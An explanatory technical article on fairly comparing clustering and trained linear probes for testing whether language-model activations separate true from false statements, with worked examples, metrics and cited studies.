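# How to Fairly Test Whether Model Representations Separate True from False Statements

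## What is being tested, and with what tools?

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and computes its output from them. Researchers can read these numbers to study what information the model holds about a sentence, and they have often asked whether the activations for true statements are separate from those for false ones. They test this with two kinds of tools, clustering and probes. Clustering divides the activations into groups without any information about which statements are true. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train, without changing the model, on activations labeled by whether the statement is true.

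A supervised probe can find a distinction in a model's activations that clustering misses. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, short texts from the database DBpedia along with two candidate topics, and tested whether its activations showed which topic was right. The standard clustering algorithm k-means was about as accurate as chance, while logistic regression, a standard probe, solved the task.

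Two details of that experiment call for caution. The researchers scored the probe on its training examples, so the score alone cannot rule out memorisation, and they ran k-means on differences between paired versions of each question (contrast pairs, covered in a separate section). But trained probes also do well on held-out data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on 1,116 statements about cities, tested them on 478 others, and got almost perfect scores from an early layer of the model onwards.

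People care about this because they hope to use activations to check a model's outputs. *Truth Is Universal*, by Bürger and colleagues, encourages that hope because their probe labels clear-cut statements as true or false with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model that gives a wrong answer may still have had the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. Probes have become a standard safety tool, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but each one needs labelled examples of its concept. Labels are hardest to get where the method would be most useful. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) consider tasks beyond human ability, for which nobody can supply reliable answers. Methods that need no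 labels are therefore attractive, but it is easy to read too much into their failures. Someone who saw only the k-means result on T5-11B might conclude that the model holds no information about the right topic, and would probably be wrong.

### From a statement to a vector

A model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Each layer in turn then updates all the vectors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 8-billion-parameter model that Poulis and colleagues mainly study, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers. Researchers usually keep only the vector from one layer at one token.

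Researchers usually take activations from the statement's last token. In models of this type, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token is the first whose vector can reflect the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this choice in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and a true version with Toronto instead. They then copied activations from the true run into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the prompt where the model forms its answer, and at the end of the statement, including the full stop. They used the activations over the full stop for the rest of their study. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped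 by that word, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

The statements come from simple templates. The best-known set, compiled by Marks and Tegmark, has sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Poulis and colleagues used 1,594 of these, half true and half false. Other sets pair Spanish words with English meanings or compare two numbers. Marks and Tegmark wanted undisputed statements that the model very likely has the information to judge, because a probe's failure on an obscure fact might only mean that the model never learned it. A fixed template also limits variation in everything except truth. This makes the experiments cleaner, but Canavan and colleagues point out that it also makes the results optimistic, since real data often contain other features that are more prominent than truth.

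Once the researchers have run every statement through the model, they have a table with 1,594 rows and 4,096 columns, and a separate list of labels. $x_i$ is the row for statement $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The average of the true rows is $\mu^+$, the average of the false rows is $\mu^-$, and the average of all the rows is $\mu$.

### Four meanings of "separate"

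Much of the confusion comes from the word "separate", which can mean at least four things about this table.

Separation can mean that the class means, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, differ. The means of any two finite samples will differ a little, so researchers compare the distance between them with the spread within each class. Poulis and colleagues compute a ratio of these two quantities for every layer and find that it peaks at different layers for different tasks.

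Separation can mean linear separability, where a flat boundary has every true statement on one side and every false one on the other. The two groups must then have different means, because each group's mean lies on the same side as its points. But groups with different means are not always linearly separable. For example, men and women differ in mean height, and no height cut-off sorts them without error.

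A third meaning is that a region with few or no points lies between two groups. *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (2015) explains that many clustering methods assume the boundary between classes runs through such a region. It also notes that standard density estimates are reliable only in low dimensions, which is a problem for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Finally, it can mean that truth is the largest source of variation in the activations, so the direction along which they vary most also separates true statements from false ones.

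An invented dataset shows how much these meanings differ. Its points are scattered evenly over a strip 20 units long and 2 units high. A point's position along the strip depends on something irrelevant, such as the region of the world a city is in. Every point in the upper half is a true statement, and every point in the lower half is a false one. The class means differ by one unit of height, and a flat boundary along the midline classifies every point correctly. But there is no gap between the classes, since the points run evenly across the midline. Truth is also far from the largest source of variation, since height accounts for 1% of the variance and length for the other 99%.

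Pulling the halves apart creates a gap two units high along the middle, but length still accounts for over 90% of the variance. If we instead relabel the original strip, with true statements on the right half and false ones on the left, truth follows the largest source of variation, but the strip again has no gap.

Real activations can resemble the first strip more than one might expect. Poulis and colleagues measured what share of the variance at layer 25 lies along the direction their probe had learned, and what share lies along the largest direction at right angles to it:

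| Statement | Along the probe's direction | Along the largest other direction |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France." | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two such facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| "37 + 15 = 52." | 1.0% | 32.6% |

Truth is plausibly the largest source of variation among the negated and joined statements, but not among the plain city statements, even though they make up about the simplest true/false dataset in use. In the fourth row, the probe's direction accounts for 3.3% of the variance, yet the probe still gets a nearly perfect score on held-out statements.

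A flat boundary that separates true from false statements in the training data is rather weak evidence unless it also works on held-out data. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at each of 28 layers and found a boundary with no training errors in 152 of the 168 combinations, including 26 of 28 layers for the city statements. But when a dataset has fewer points than dimensions, some flat boundary will fit almost any labelling of it, including random labels, and 1,116 training statements in 4,096 dimensions is far fewer points than dimensions.

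### Splitting without labels

k-means with two clusters looks for two centres, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that make the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible:

$$J = \sum_i \min_{j \in \{1,2\}} \lVert x_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

The procedure starts from two centres, often two randomly chosen data points. In the assignment step, each point joins the cluster of the nearer centre. In the update step, each centre moves to the average of the points in its cluster. The two steps alternate until no point changes cluster. Neither step can increase $J$, so the procedure always converges, but the solution depends on the starting centres and is sometimes poor. The usual remedy is to run the procedure from several starts, and Farquhar and colleagues used 50 random seeds.

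Minimising the scatter within clusters also maximises the scatter between their centres, because the two add up to the total squared distance of all points from the overall mean, which is fixed. The best two-way split under k-means is therefore the one that accounts for the most variance. On the first strip, a cut across the middle of its length leaves an average squared distance of 8.7 from each point to its cluster's centre, while a cut along the midline, which matches truth, leaves 33.4. k-means makes the cut across, so each cluster is half true and half false. It does the same on the strip with the empty band, where the figures are 10.7 and 33.4. A method that looked for regions of low density could find that band, but k-means does not look for them.

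Scikit-learn's documentation page *Clustering*, which covers a widely used Python implementation, says the method assumes that clusters are convex and about equally wide in every direction, and that its objective works poorly on elongated ones. It adds that distances become inflated in very high dimensions and suggests reducing the number of dimensions before clustering.

The usual way to reduce them is principal component analysis, which also provides a second way to split the data. The top principal component is the direction $v$ of length 1 along which the centred activations vary most:

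$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(v \cdot (x_i - \mu)\big)^2$$

Researchers split the data by computing each point's position along $v_1$ and separating positive values from negative ones. This requires no labels and no random start, but it assumes that truth is the largest source of variation. Cutting at zero also assumes that the overall mean falls between the two classes, which is reasonable when they are about equal in size.

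The assumption sometimes holds. When Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's and LLaMA-2-70B's representations of their curated statements along the top two principal components, the true and false statements visibly separated. In the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, statements comparing two numbers grouped instead by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

### Training a probe with labels

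Logistic regression gives each statement a probability of being true,

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

This penalty grows steeply as the probe becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the training mean and then leave out $b$, so the probe consists only of a direction $w$, their truth direction. They also penalise large weights, which matters because they fit 4,096 weights to about a thousand examples.

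Logistic regression and k-means with two clusters both draw a flat boundary, which for k-means is the plane halfway between the centres. They can draw the same boundaries but choose among them differently. K-means picks the boundary that accounts for the most variance, while logistic regression picks the one that best fits the labels, however little variance lies across it. On the first strip, logistic regression can put nearly all its weight on height and ignore length. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), which compares probes with density-based clustering on image models, similarly notes that a probe can use labels to divide data even where the density is uniform, while density-based clustering needs a dip between two peaks.

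The difference-of-means probe is simpler still. It takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one,

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

and scores a statement by $\theta \cdot x_i$. There is nothing to optimise. Some papers file it under unsupervised methods for that reason or a similar one, but nobody can compute the two averages without knowing which statements are true, so here it counts as supervised.

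Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means, which they call mass-mean probing, because of a weakness in logistic regression. If a second feature varies in the data along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts $w$ to cancel the interference. This improves the classification, but $w$ no longer points along the direction in which the model encodes truth. To test whether this difference affects the model's output, they trained both probes on the city statements, then added each probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while it processed false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 1 means that the model labels the false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 for the difference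 of means and 0.55 for logistic regression.

As a classifier, though, the plain difference of means has a weakness too, and the strip shows it. With 100 true and 100 false points, the two averages will typically differ by about 0.8 units of length through sampling luck alone, next to the real difference of one unit in height. Since the points spread ten times as far in length as in height, that accident dominates the scores, and a probe with a typical amount of bad luck gets about 53% right. The remedy is to divide out the spread within each class. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's own mean, the corrected score is

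$$\theta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} x_i$$

which is the classical method of linear discriminant analysis. On the strip it shrinks the accidental part almost to nothing.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) shows the same effect in language models for a range of concepts. The corrected version improved on the plain difference of means by 0.002 AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on 54 easy cases, and by 0.117 on 22 hard ones. So a difference-of-means probe can do poorly even when another linear probe easily recovers the information, and supervised methods can disagree with each other as well as with unsupervised ones.

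### The scores

Accuracy is the share of statements that a method classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold for a probe and, for a clustering, on which of the two groups we call "true", a choice known as orientation.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores above a randomly drawn false one. It needs no threshold, so a probe can have perfect AUROC but mediocre accuracy if its threshold is badly chosen.

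Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much a statement's cluster reveals about its label, after subtracting what a random grouping would reveal on average. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) describes a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the typical random grouping, and slightly negative values are possible. Swapping the names of the clusters leaves AMI unchanged, so testers don't have to decide which cluster stands for "true" before computing it.

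Accuracy, AUROC and AMI are not interchangeable, and a table that puts a probe's AUROC beside a clustering's AMI exaggerates the difference between the two methods. If two classes of equal size follow bell curves whose means lie one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is 0.76. The best threshold classifies 69% of cases correctly, but the AMI between the resulting split and the labels is about 0.11. Even a split that agrees with the labels 90% of the time has an AMI of only about 0.53.

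The silhouette measures something else, namely how compact the groups are. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. As *Scalable and Distributed Silhouette Approximation* (2026) sets out, following Peter Rousseeuw's definition of 1987, the score runs from −1 to 1, and the score of a whole clustering is the average over its points:

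$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The silhouette score doesn't use truth labels unless researchers use the labels themselves as the clusters. In simulations, *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) found a silhouette of about 0.52 for k-means on data built to imitate distinct cell populations, clearly higher than on random data or a single bell-shaped cloud. A value like that doesn't prove there is a gap between clusters. When k-means cuts the evenly filled strip across the middle, the two halves have a silhouette of about 0.6, even though there is no gap between them and the split is unrelated to truth. The true/false labelling of the same points has a silhouette close to 0, even though a flat boundary separates the two classes without error.

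## Why can clustering miss a distinction that a trained probe finds?

Clustering can miss a distinction for at least three reasons. Another feature may account for more of the variation in the activations. There may be too few examples to locate the right direction without labels. Or the activations may run from false to true without a gap, leaving no separate groups to find. Any of these could make k-means score at chance where a probe succeeds, as it did on T5-11B, so a chance score doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

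### Another feature is more prominent

K-means failed to separate true from false statements on the evenly filled strip, which had no clusters. It can also fail when the true and false statements form two clean groups. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first depends on the statement's topic and is 3 for cities and −3 for animals, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second depends on truth and is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Half of the statements on each topic are true. On a plot, the statements form four clumps centered at the corners of a rectangle 6 units wide and 2 units high.

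Relative to the noise, the true and false groups are more clearly separated than the two topics. The centres of the true and false groups are 6.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 6 for the topics. A probe that uses only the second number and classifies statements with positive values as true is right 99.96% of the time.

But k-means measures distance in the original units, where topic is the bigger difference. The table shows the average squared distance from a point to its cluster's centre under each split, which is the quantity that k-means minimises:

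| Split | Left over on the topic axis | Left over on the truth axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By topic | 1 | 1.09 | 2.09 |
| By truth | 10 | 0.09 | 10.09 |

K-means therefore splits by topic, and each of its clusters is half true and half false. More random starts won't fix this, because the topic split scores better on the k-means objective. A few starts would end at the truth split, where neither step of the algorithm can improve the score, but the usual practice of keeping the best of several runs would discard those runs. Principal component analysis also picks out topic first, because the topic axis holds 90% of the variance.

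A tester who knows the topics can remove this obstacle by subtracting each topic's mean from its statements. The two topics then have the same mean, and only noise remains on the topic axis. Splitting by truth now leaves a variance of 1.09 within the clusters. The main alternative, splitting the topic noise down the middle, leaves about 1.45, because halving a bell curve removes only 64% of its variance. K-means therefore separates true from false statements without truth labels. Principal component analysis is less reliable here because the variance along the truth axis is 1.09, only slightly more than the topic noise's variance of 1. In a small sample, the top component can tilt well away from the truth axis.

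Subtracting the topic means works here partly because true statements are equally common in both topics. If 90% of the city statements but only 10% of the animal statements were true, the topic means would contain most of the difference between true and false, and subtracting them would remove it. Splitting by truth would then reduce the remaining variance by only about 0.13, while a cut through the topic noise would reduce it by 0.64, so k-means would choose a useless split again. The tester also has to know the competing feature, which is easy for a topic and harder for something like sentence rhythm.

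The tester could also ask for four clusters instead of two. With good starting points, k-means finds the four clumps, and nearly all the statements in each cluster have the same truth value. The tester must still decide whether to pair the clusters by topic, by truth, or diagonally, with true city statements alongside false animal statements, and the distances do not show which pairing corresponds to truth. Even this nearly perfect result has an AMI of only about 0.67 with the truth labels, because AMI (under its usual normalisation) penalises the extra division by topic. The approach also scales badly, since ten independent two-way features would produce 1,024 clumps, nearly as many as the 1,116 city statements on which Poulis and colleagues trained their probes.

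Variance in real activations can be far more concentrated in a few directions than in this example. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studied how far 21 models share representations between languages. In Qwen3-8B, at the layer where the paper's measure of sharing peaked, two principal components held 98% of the variance. Information about a text's language lay largely outside such dominant directions. Trained probes could find it, but measures driven by variance discarded it or gave it little weight. Variance was more spread out in some other models, with XGLM-4.5B needing 1,702 components to reach 98% and OPT-6.7B needing 3,477.

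*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) cites Timkey and van Schijndel's 2021 finding that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate the Euclidean distance between activations, which k-means relies on. An offset shared by all activations doesn't change the clusters, because it moves every point and every centre by the same amount, so a large dimension can distort them only if it varies among the statements being tested. Template sentences vary less than text in ten languages, but even among the plain city statements of Poulis and colleagues, another direction accounted for more of the variance than the probe's direction did. Researchers have also added irrelevant features to prompts to test whether unsupervised methods find those features instead of truth.

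### There are too few examples

Clustering can fail even without a competing feature. Suppose true statements are centred on a vector $m$ and false ones on $-m$ in a $d$-dimensional space, with independent noise of variance 1 in each dimension. Let $d$ be 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and let the squared length of $m$ be 1.5.

Someone who knew $m$ exactly could classify a new statement by the sign of $m \cdot x$ and be right with probability $\Phi(\lVert m \rVert)$, or 89%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. No method can do better, because the two classes overlap.

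The difficulty is finding $m$. The squared distance between two statements averages 8,192 if they are in the same class and 8,198 if they are in opposite classes. Noise makes this distance vary by about 181 from pair to pair, so it is almost useless for telling whether two statements belong to the same class.

Labels allow the noise to average out. Flip the sign of every false statement's activation, so that all $n$ examples are centred on $m$, and take their mean. (With equal classes this is half the difference of means.) The result is $m$ plus leftover noise with a squared length of about $d/n$. When the tester uses this estimate to score a new true statement, the score averages $\lVert m \rVert^2$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lVert m \rVert^2 + d/n}$, which gives an accuracy of

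$$\Phi\left(\frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert m \rVert^2 + d/n}}\right)$$

With 1,000 labelled examples this is about 74%. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (Lelarge and Miolane, 2019) derives an equivalent formula for very large $n$ and $d$ and proves that no other use of the labelled data does better in this model.

Principal component analysis has to find $m$ without labels. The true variance is 2.5 along $m$ and 1 in every direction at right angles to it, so with unlimited data $m$ would stand out clearly. In a finite sample, some directions have a high variance by chance, and the highest of these variances grows with the number of dimensions. For pure noise with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the highest sample variance is close to $(1 + \sqrt{d/n})^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of examples. With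 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples, that is about 9.1, well above the true variance of 2.5 along $m$.

Whether the top component has anything to do with $m$ depends on a sharp threshold:

$$\lVert m \rVert^2 > \sqrt{d/n}$$

Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. The survey *Spectrum of deformed random matrices and free probability* (2016) gives the same condition in terms of the true variance along the special direction, which has to exceed $1 + \sqrt{d/n}$. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, work out how close the top component comes to the true direction. Below the threshold, in the limit of large samples and dimensions, the two are at right angles. Above it, with $c = d/n$, the squared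 cosine of the angle between them is

$$1 - \frac{c\,(1 + \lVert m \rVert^2)}{\lVert m \rVert^2\,(\lVert m \rVert^2 + c)}$$

With 1,000 examples, the threshold is 2.02, so a squared length of 1.5 is too small and the top component is useless. With 4,000 examples, the threshold falls to 1.01, the squared cosine is 0.32, and the top component classifies 76% of statements correctly once someone has chosen its orientation correctly.

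| Method | 1,000 examples | 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ known exactly | 89% | 89% |
| Labelled difference of means | 74% | 83% |
| Top principal component, no labels | 50% | 76% |

The labelled method has no such threshold. Even 100 labelled examples would give about 59% accuracy, while the unlabelled method stays at chance until it has roughly 1,820 examples. Past that point the gap narrows quickly, and 4,000 unlabelled examples give about the same accuracy as 1,300 labelled ones. The threshold is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the distance, so halving $\lVert m \rVert^2$ would quadruple the number of unlabelled examples needed.

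Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering* that a cleverer clustering algorithm would not do better. For two clusters, their threshold is the same one in different units. Below it, they find, no method can assign points to clusters better than chance, however long it runs. Above it, principal component analysis does almost as well as the best possible method. They used techniques from statistical physics that they describe as exact but non-rigorous, and Lelarge and Miolane built on later work that made this kind of result rigorous. So a tester with 1,000 statements in this model needs more statements, some labels, or other information, such as which statements are opposites of each other.

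The example also shows why held-out data matter. With 1,000 examples, the labelled difference of means would correctly classify 99% of its training statements but only 74% of new ones. Accuracy is higher on the training statements because each one's noise is part of the average used to score it. A comparison on training data would make the probe's advantage over clustering look twice as large as it is.

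Real activations do not have equal noise in every dimension, so these figures are not predictions about any language model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that what a single layer adds to Llama's activations is concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. If the noise in the example filled only 800 dimensions, the threshold with 1,000 examples would be 0.89, and the top component would reach about 79%. But uneven variance also allows a competing feature to take over the top component.

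For simple template statements, a shortage of examples is probably not the main obstacle. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, the truth direction accounts for 0.06% of the variance, while the weakest probe direction that Poulis and colleagues measured accounted for 1.0%. A subtler distinction, or one with only a few dozen examples, could easily fall below the threshold.

### There is no gap between the groups

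True and false statements might lie at two ends of one continuous cloud. A probe can still divide the cloud, but density-based clustering can't separate the two groups because there is no sparse region between them.

The effect is less drastic for k-means, which will split even a continuous cloud in two. If truth varies along the cloud's longest direction, the split can match truth quite well. But without a gap, truth is at a disadvantage against features that have one. A two-way split removes nearly all of the variance along an axis with two tight clumps, 75% along an evenly filled axis, and 64% along a bell-shaped one. A bell-shaped axis therefore needs over one and a half times the variance of a tightly clumped one before k-means will split along it instead.

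The clearest comparison of probes with density-based clustering comes from vision networks. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Diego Doimo recorded the activations of several networks on 90,000 photographs from 300 classes. One of them was ResNet152, a 152-layer network trained to name the object in a picture. Doimo used a clustering method to look for peaks in the density of the activations at each layer, then compared the peaks with the class labels using the adjusted Rand index. Like AMI, this index is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones.

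At the input, the photographs formed two main peaks, roughly the light pictures and the dark ones. By layer 34 these had merged into one. Two new peaks appeared by layer 97, one mostly of animals and one mostly of objects, and at layer 142 they still contained 97% of the photographs. Up to that point, the peaks did not correspond to the 300 classes. They broke up into individual classes only in the last ten or so layers, where the index of correspondence between peaks and classes rose from 0 to 0.55.

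Doimo also trained probes on the same network, using five sixths of the photographs for training and the rest for testing. The probes' accuracy rose almost linearly from layer to layer, both for the 300 classes and for animals against objects. So for most of the network's depth, a probe could partly tell the 300 classes apart even though the clustering score for those classes was zero.

Image GPT, a network trained without labels to generate images, illustrates this even better and is more similar to a language model. At around its 20th layer, 35% of a photograph's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to the same class, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance. Yet the agreement between density peaks and classes was essentially zero at every layer. Similar photographs lay near each other but did not form separate clumps.

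A method may also fail to find a gap that exists. On the raw photographs, one density estimate found 4 peaks, and another, which averaged over smaller neighbourhoods, found 49.

A network's training partly determines whether a distinction forms clumps in its representations. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained image classifiers on broad categories, then checked whether clustering could recover the narrower classes within them. AMI was low when the broad categories were natural, such as kinds of animal. It was much higher when the narrower classes were assigned to broad categories at random, plausibly because the network had to learn separate features for each unrelated class. The accuracy of linear probes rose almost steadily with depth while clustering scores went up and down, so the best layer for a probe was not always the best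 for clustering. Retraining a network gave similar clustering scores but very different clusters.

Something similar may hold for truth. To predict text, a language model only has to keep information about truth in a form that later layers can use. That doesn't obviously require it to put true and false statements in separate clusters.

### Emotions in seven language models

Few published studies have run both clustering and a trained probe on the same language-model activations. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) is one of the most thorough, though it is about emotion rather than truth. The researchers used 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They asked seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, to identify the emotion in each comment. They then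 took the activation at the last position of the prompt, scaled it to length 1, and ran k-means with every number of clusters from 2 to 35.

In all seven models, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters, which roughly matched positive and negative emotion. For comments with a clearly positive or negative label, the clusters had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 0.783 to 0.837, using whichever assignment of the clusters to positive and negative scored higher. With 28 clusters, agreement with the 28 labels was weak, with AMI peaking at 0.171 to 0.213 depending on the model.

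The researchers also trained linear probes on 70% of the comments, chose the settings on 15% and tested on the rest. They scored the probes by macro F1, which is higher when a probe finds more of a label's comments without over-using the label, and which counts rare and common labels equally. The probes scored 0.360 to 0.404 on the 28 labels, where random guessing would score below 0.04. They scored 0.514 to 0.556 on seven broader families of emotion and 0.623 to 0.654 on four classes of sentiment. So the activations held much information about specific emotions that the clusters largely missed, though the probes were also far from perfect. Because AMI and F1 are different scales, the difference between the two scores does not measure how much the clusters missed.

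The results fit the idea that the main feature is whether a comment is positive or negative, and that specific emotions are smaller variations within it. Two comments with different labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, ended up in the same cluster about twice as often as comments from different families. The average activations for the 28 labels also spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions, so they had much more structure than the best two-way split captures.

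But other explanations are possible. Iyer and colleagues note that emotions may form a continuous or hierarchical space that k-means cannot capture well. The labels are also very uneven, with 12,823 neutral comments and only 39 expressing grief out of 36,308. Giving those 39 comments their own cluster would barely improve the k-means objective, however distinctive they are, and the researchers did not repeat the full analysis on balanced data. Some of the mismatch between clusters and labels may also come from the labels, since annotators often disagreed about nervousness.

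The clustering scores also depended heavily on how the researchers extracted the activations. In the smallest model, the best AMI with the 28 labels was 0.106 when the model just read the comment and 0.171 when the researchers prompted it for the emotion. Averaging the activations over all of the comment's tokens, instead of using the last position, lowered the 0.171 to 0.045. Someone who tried only averaging might have concluded that the model barely distinguishes emotions.

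The probe test also has a small flaw, because Iyer and colleagues ran it at the layer where clustering agreed best with the 28 labels and chose that layer using data that included the probes' test comments. This is unlikely to explain scores ten times chance level, but the scores are not clean estimates of how a probe would do at a layer chosen in advance.

### When clustering succeeds and the probe fails

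Clustering can also find a distinction that a linear probe misses. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) gives an example with four well-separated clusters of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Linear probes classify shape perfectly but colour with only 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

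One layout with this property puts red squares at the top left, blue squares at the top right, blue circles at the bottom left and red circles at the bottom right. A horizontal line separates the shapes, but no straight line separates the colours, because each colour occupies two opposite corners. The best line cuts off one corner and gets 75% right. Logistic regression does not find that line, because the effects of its training examples cancel out and its weights end up at zero. K-means with four clusters separates the colours, with a single colour in each cluster.

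Truth could be laid out like this. If true city statements and true animal statements sat at opposite corners, a linear probe trained on both topics would fail, though one trained on either topic alone would work perfectly. A probe that can draw curved boundaries would also succeed on both topics together. So a failed linear probe, like a failed clustering, doesn't rule out that the model represents the distinction in some other arrangement.

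Laina and colleagues reverse the usual test to catch such cases. They cluster the activations first and then train a linear model to predict each image's cluster from human labels for its contents. Across a range of image models, this measure mostly agreed with ordinary linear probes, with some exceptions. Among the ResNet-50 versions, DINO scored higher than MoCo-v3 with an ordinary probe (75.3% to 74.6%), but MoCo-v3's clusters were easier to predict from the human labels. The AMI between predicted and actual clusters was 0.64 for MoCo-v3 and 0.61 for DINO.

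## What changes when each statement is paired with its opposite?

To subtract topic means, a tester has to know each statement's topic. Pairing each statement with its opposite removes that requirement. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) gave language models every question twice, once with each of two possible answers, and compared the activations. Both versions are about the same topic, so subtracting one activation from the other largely cancels the topic's effect. The difference should mostly reflect that one version is true and the other false.

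### Building and centring the pairs

In one of their pairs, the question is whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie." is positive or negative. The two versions are identical except for the answer at the end, which is "positive" in the first and "negative" in the second. Researchers can write such a pair without knowing which answer is right. For a yes-or-no question, let $x_i^{\text{yes}}$ be the activation at the last token of the version that ends in "Yes", and $x_i^{\text{no}}$ the activation at the last token of the version that ends in "No".

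These two activations differ because one version is true, but also because they come from different answer words. The effect of the answer word is similar in every pair and often large. Burns and colleagues remove it by centring the two halves separately, where a bar marks an average over all questions:

$$z_i^{\text{yes}} = x_i^{\text{yes}} - \bar{x}^{\text{yes}}, \qquad z_i^{\text{no}} = x_i^{\text{no}} - \bar{x}^{\text{no}}$$

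Centring all the activations around one shared mean would still leave the "yes" and "no" activations in two clusters on opposite sides of that mean. A clustering method would probably find those clusters instead of separating true statements from false ones.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, explain the effect of pairing by writing each activation as a sum of features, some common to both halves of the pair and some not. The difference $d_i = z_i^{\text{yes}} - z_i^{\text{no}}$ cancels the common features, and centring removes the feature for the answer word, which leaves truth as the most obvious feature.

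Centring removes only what the answer word adds to every pair alike, so it can't correct for final words that vary from pair to pair, as in "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) therefore ends both sentences with a full stop and takes the activations at that shared token. With the full stop, a single direction fitted to the pair differences scored 0.094 AUROC below a full trained probe on average. Without it, the shortfall was only 0.016, which Vicidomini attributes to the identity of the last word rather than to a better measurement of truth.

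### The topic example with pairs

In the earlier example, each activation had a topic number (3 or −3, with a noise standard deviation of 1) and a truth number (1 or −1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3). K-means split the statements by topic. Now suppose every statement has an opposite with its own independent noise, and "yes" is the right answer to half the questions.

The two statements in a pair have the same topic, so their topic numbers differ only by noise, with a variance of 2. Their truth numbers differ by about 2 in either direction, with a variance of 4.18, so truth is now the largest source of variation. Splitting the differences by truth leaves a variance of 2.18 within the clusters, while splitting them at the midpoint of the topic noise leaves about 4.91. K-means therefore splits by truth and almost never puts a pair in the wrong cluster.

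This still works when "yes" is right for 90% of the city questions and 10% of the animal questions, an imbalance that made subtracting topic means fail. But it fails if "yes" is right for 90% of all the questions, because the average "yes" activation then contains much of the truth feature, which centring removes. The variance along the truth axis falls to 1.62, below that of the topic noise. In this example, the top principal component captures noise instead of truth once "yes" is right more than about 87% of the time.

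Canavan and colleagues tested such one-sided training sets with solutions to school maths problems, and the results only partly fit this account. When every training solution was correct, CCS and principal component analysis did much worse than on a balanced set, as expected. When every training solution was wrong, they did at least as well as on the balanced set, which surprised the researchers. This may be because centring subtracts only the average difference, so some variation along the truth direction remains if the activations differ more in some pairs than in others.

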